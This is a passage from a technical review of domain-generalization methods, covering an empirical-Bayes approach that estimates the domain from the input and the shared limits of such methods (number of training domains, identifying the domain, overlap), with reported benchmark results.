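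Gupta and colleagues warn that context may also lead a model to rely on a misleading correlation that predicts well in one domain.

### Estimating the domain from the window

A 2026 method dispenses with separate context and estimates the domain from the input itself. Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes*, assume a hidden variable z whose frequency differs between domains, while p(x|z) and p(y|z) stay the same. This is the situation in the averaging equation for hidden variables. Their prediction is

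$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_e p(e\mid x)\int p(y\mid z)\,p(z\mid x,e)\,dz ,$$

where e runs over the training domains. The model makes one prediction for each training domain and weights it by how plausible that domain is, given x. "Empirical Bayes" means that the data, and not the researcher, set the prior distribution of z.

An example shows why the weights must depend on x. Suppose z is 1 for 20% of patients in one hospital and 80% in another, and a particular measurement x is nine times as likely when z = 1 as when z = 0. A patient with that measurement has a 69% chance of z = 1 in the first hospital and 97% in the second. Averaging these with equal weights gives 83%. But the measurement is more common in the second hospital, so that hospital should get a weight of 0.74, which gives the correct average of 90%.

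That 90% is also the rate in the two hospitals' pooled records, which is what ERM estimates. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, ERM and this method would converge to the same predictions. The assumption about z can help the model learn the pooled conditional from limited data, but it can't remove the difference between hospitals. At a new hospital where z is 1 for 5% of patients, the model would still predict 90%, when the correct rate is 32%.

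Against ERM, IRM, VREx and a fourth method that makes domains' training gradients alike, the method came first in all five of Slavutsky and colleagues' experiments. In a simulation built to match the assumptions, it had 92.8% accuracy, against 57.7% for ERM and 93.4% for the best possible predictor. Results on real data were closer:

- For telling quasars from stars in a new region of the sky, accuracy was 92.1%, against 89.7% for ERM.
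- For detecting bowel cancer from gut bacteria in a new study, accuracy was 59.1% against 58.7%. The predicted probabilities were much better than ERM's, with a log loss of 0.85 against 1.69, but always answering 50% would have scored 0.69.
- For predicting sepsis in a new group of intensive care patients, the AUROC was 0.740, against 0.692 for ERM and 0.724 for IRM. The difference from IRM was not statistically significant.

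The sepsis task is the closest to a time-series problem, though its inputs are summaries of the first 24 hours rather than the hourly recordings. The model was trained on five groups, each defined by data source and hospital unit, and tested on a sixth.

Slavutsky and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test the assumptions about z directly, because z is never observed. They suggest judging the assumptions by accuracy in held-out domains, which is reasonable evidence about domains similar to those held out. The sky survey shows how much this similarity matters. For every test object, the model gave its largest weight to the same training region, the one whose brightness distribution was closest to the test region's.

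### Conditions these methods share

Methods that allow the conditional to vary have to learn how it varies from the training domains, and each domain is roughly one data point. Slavutsky and colleagues prove, for a simple case with a two-valued z, that the error of the correctly weighted prediction shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of training domains. Adding patients from the same five hospitals doesn't increase m. The kind of domain also matters. In the reference-signal example, a thousand more watches with gains 1 and 2 would be consistent with both rules for the cut-off, while a few with gains between 1 and 2 would favour the proportional rule. Many time-series benchmarks offer little such variety. WOODS, for example, has two to four training domains on each real task after one is held out.

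Information available at test time must also identify the domain, or at least the property of it that changes the label. Müller and colleagues found in a simulation that more context examples make the domain easier to identify, and that similar domains need more of them. For example, telling apart two gains that differ by δ with 98% accuracy takes about 17/δ² readings of a reference signal of size 1, which is 17 readings for gains of 1 and 2 but 1,700 for gains of 1 and 1.1. Telling similar domains apart usually matters less, though, because their rules are nearly the same.

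The third condition is overlap, and adding context changes where it has to hold. A window of 384 numbers with 25 other windows as context is an input of nearly 10,000 numbers, and no two domains will produce the same one. The domains instead have to overlap in the property that the model extracts from the context, such as the gain. Müller and colleagues show what happens without this overlap. They predicted bicycle rentals from the weather, with seasons as domains, and trained on every season but winter. The mean squared error on familiar seasons was 2.09 with context and 2.21 without. In winter it was 5.7 with context and 6.1 without, so context did little to prevent the failure.

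Context did reveal that winter was new. The distance from the summary of the context to its nearest neighbours in the training data separated winter from the familiar seasons perfectly (an AUROC of 100%, against 58% for the same measure on single inputs). The watch with a gain of 3 would stand out too, since its reference average would lie almost three standard deviations from anything expected in training.

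Detecting a new domain can help choose between two models, but it doesn't supply the right rule for that domain. Müller and colleagues tested this on coloured digits, where colour predicts the label well in training but misleads in the test domain, much as the slow wave does in Spurious-Fourier. An ordinary model had 84.6% accuracy on familiar domains and 10.2% on the new one. A model that relied on shape alone had about 73% on both. Switching to the shape model whenever the context looked unfamiliar gave 84.1% on familiar domains and 73.1% on the new one, while the same switch based on single images gave 84.0% and 14.0%. They took the shape model as given, whereas every method failed to find such a model on Spurious-Fourier without test labels.
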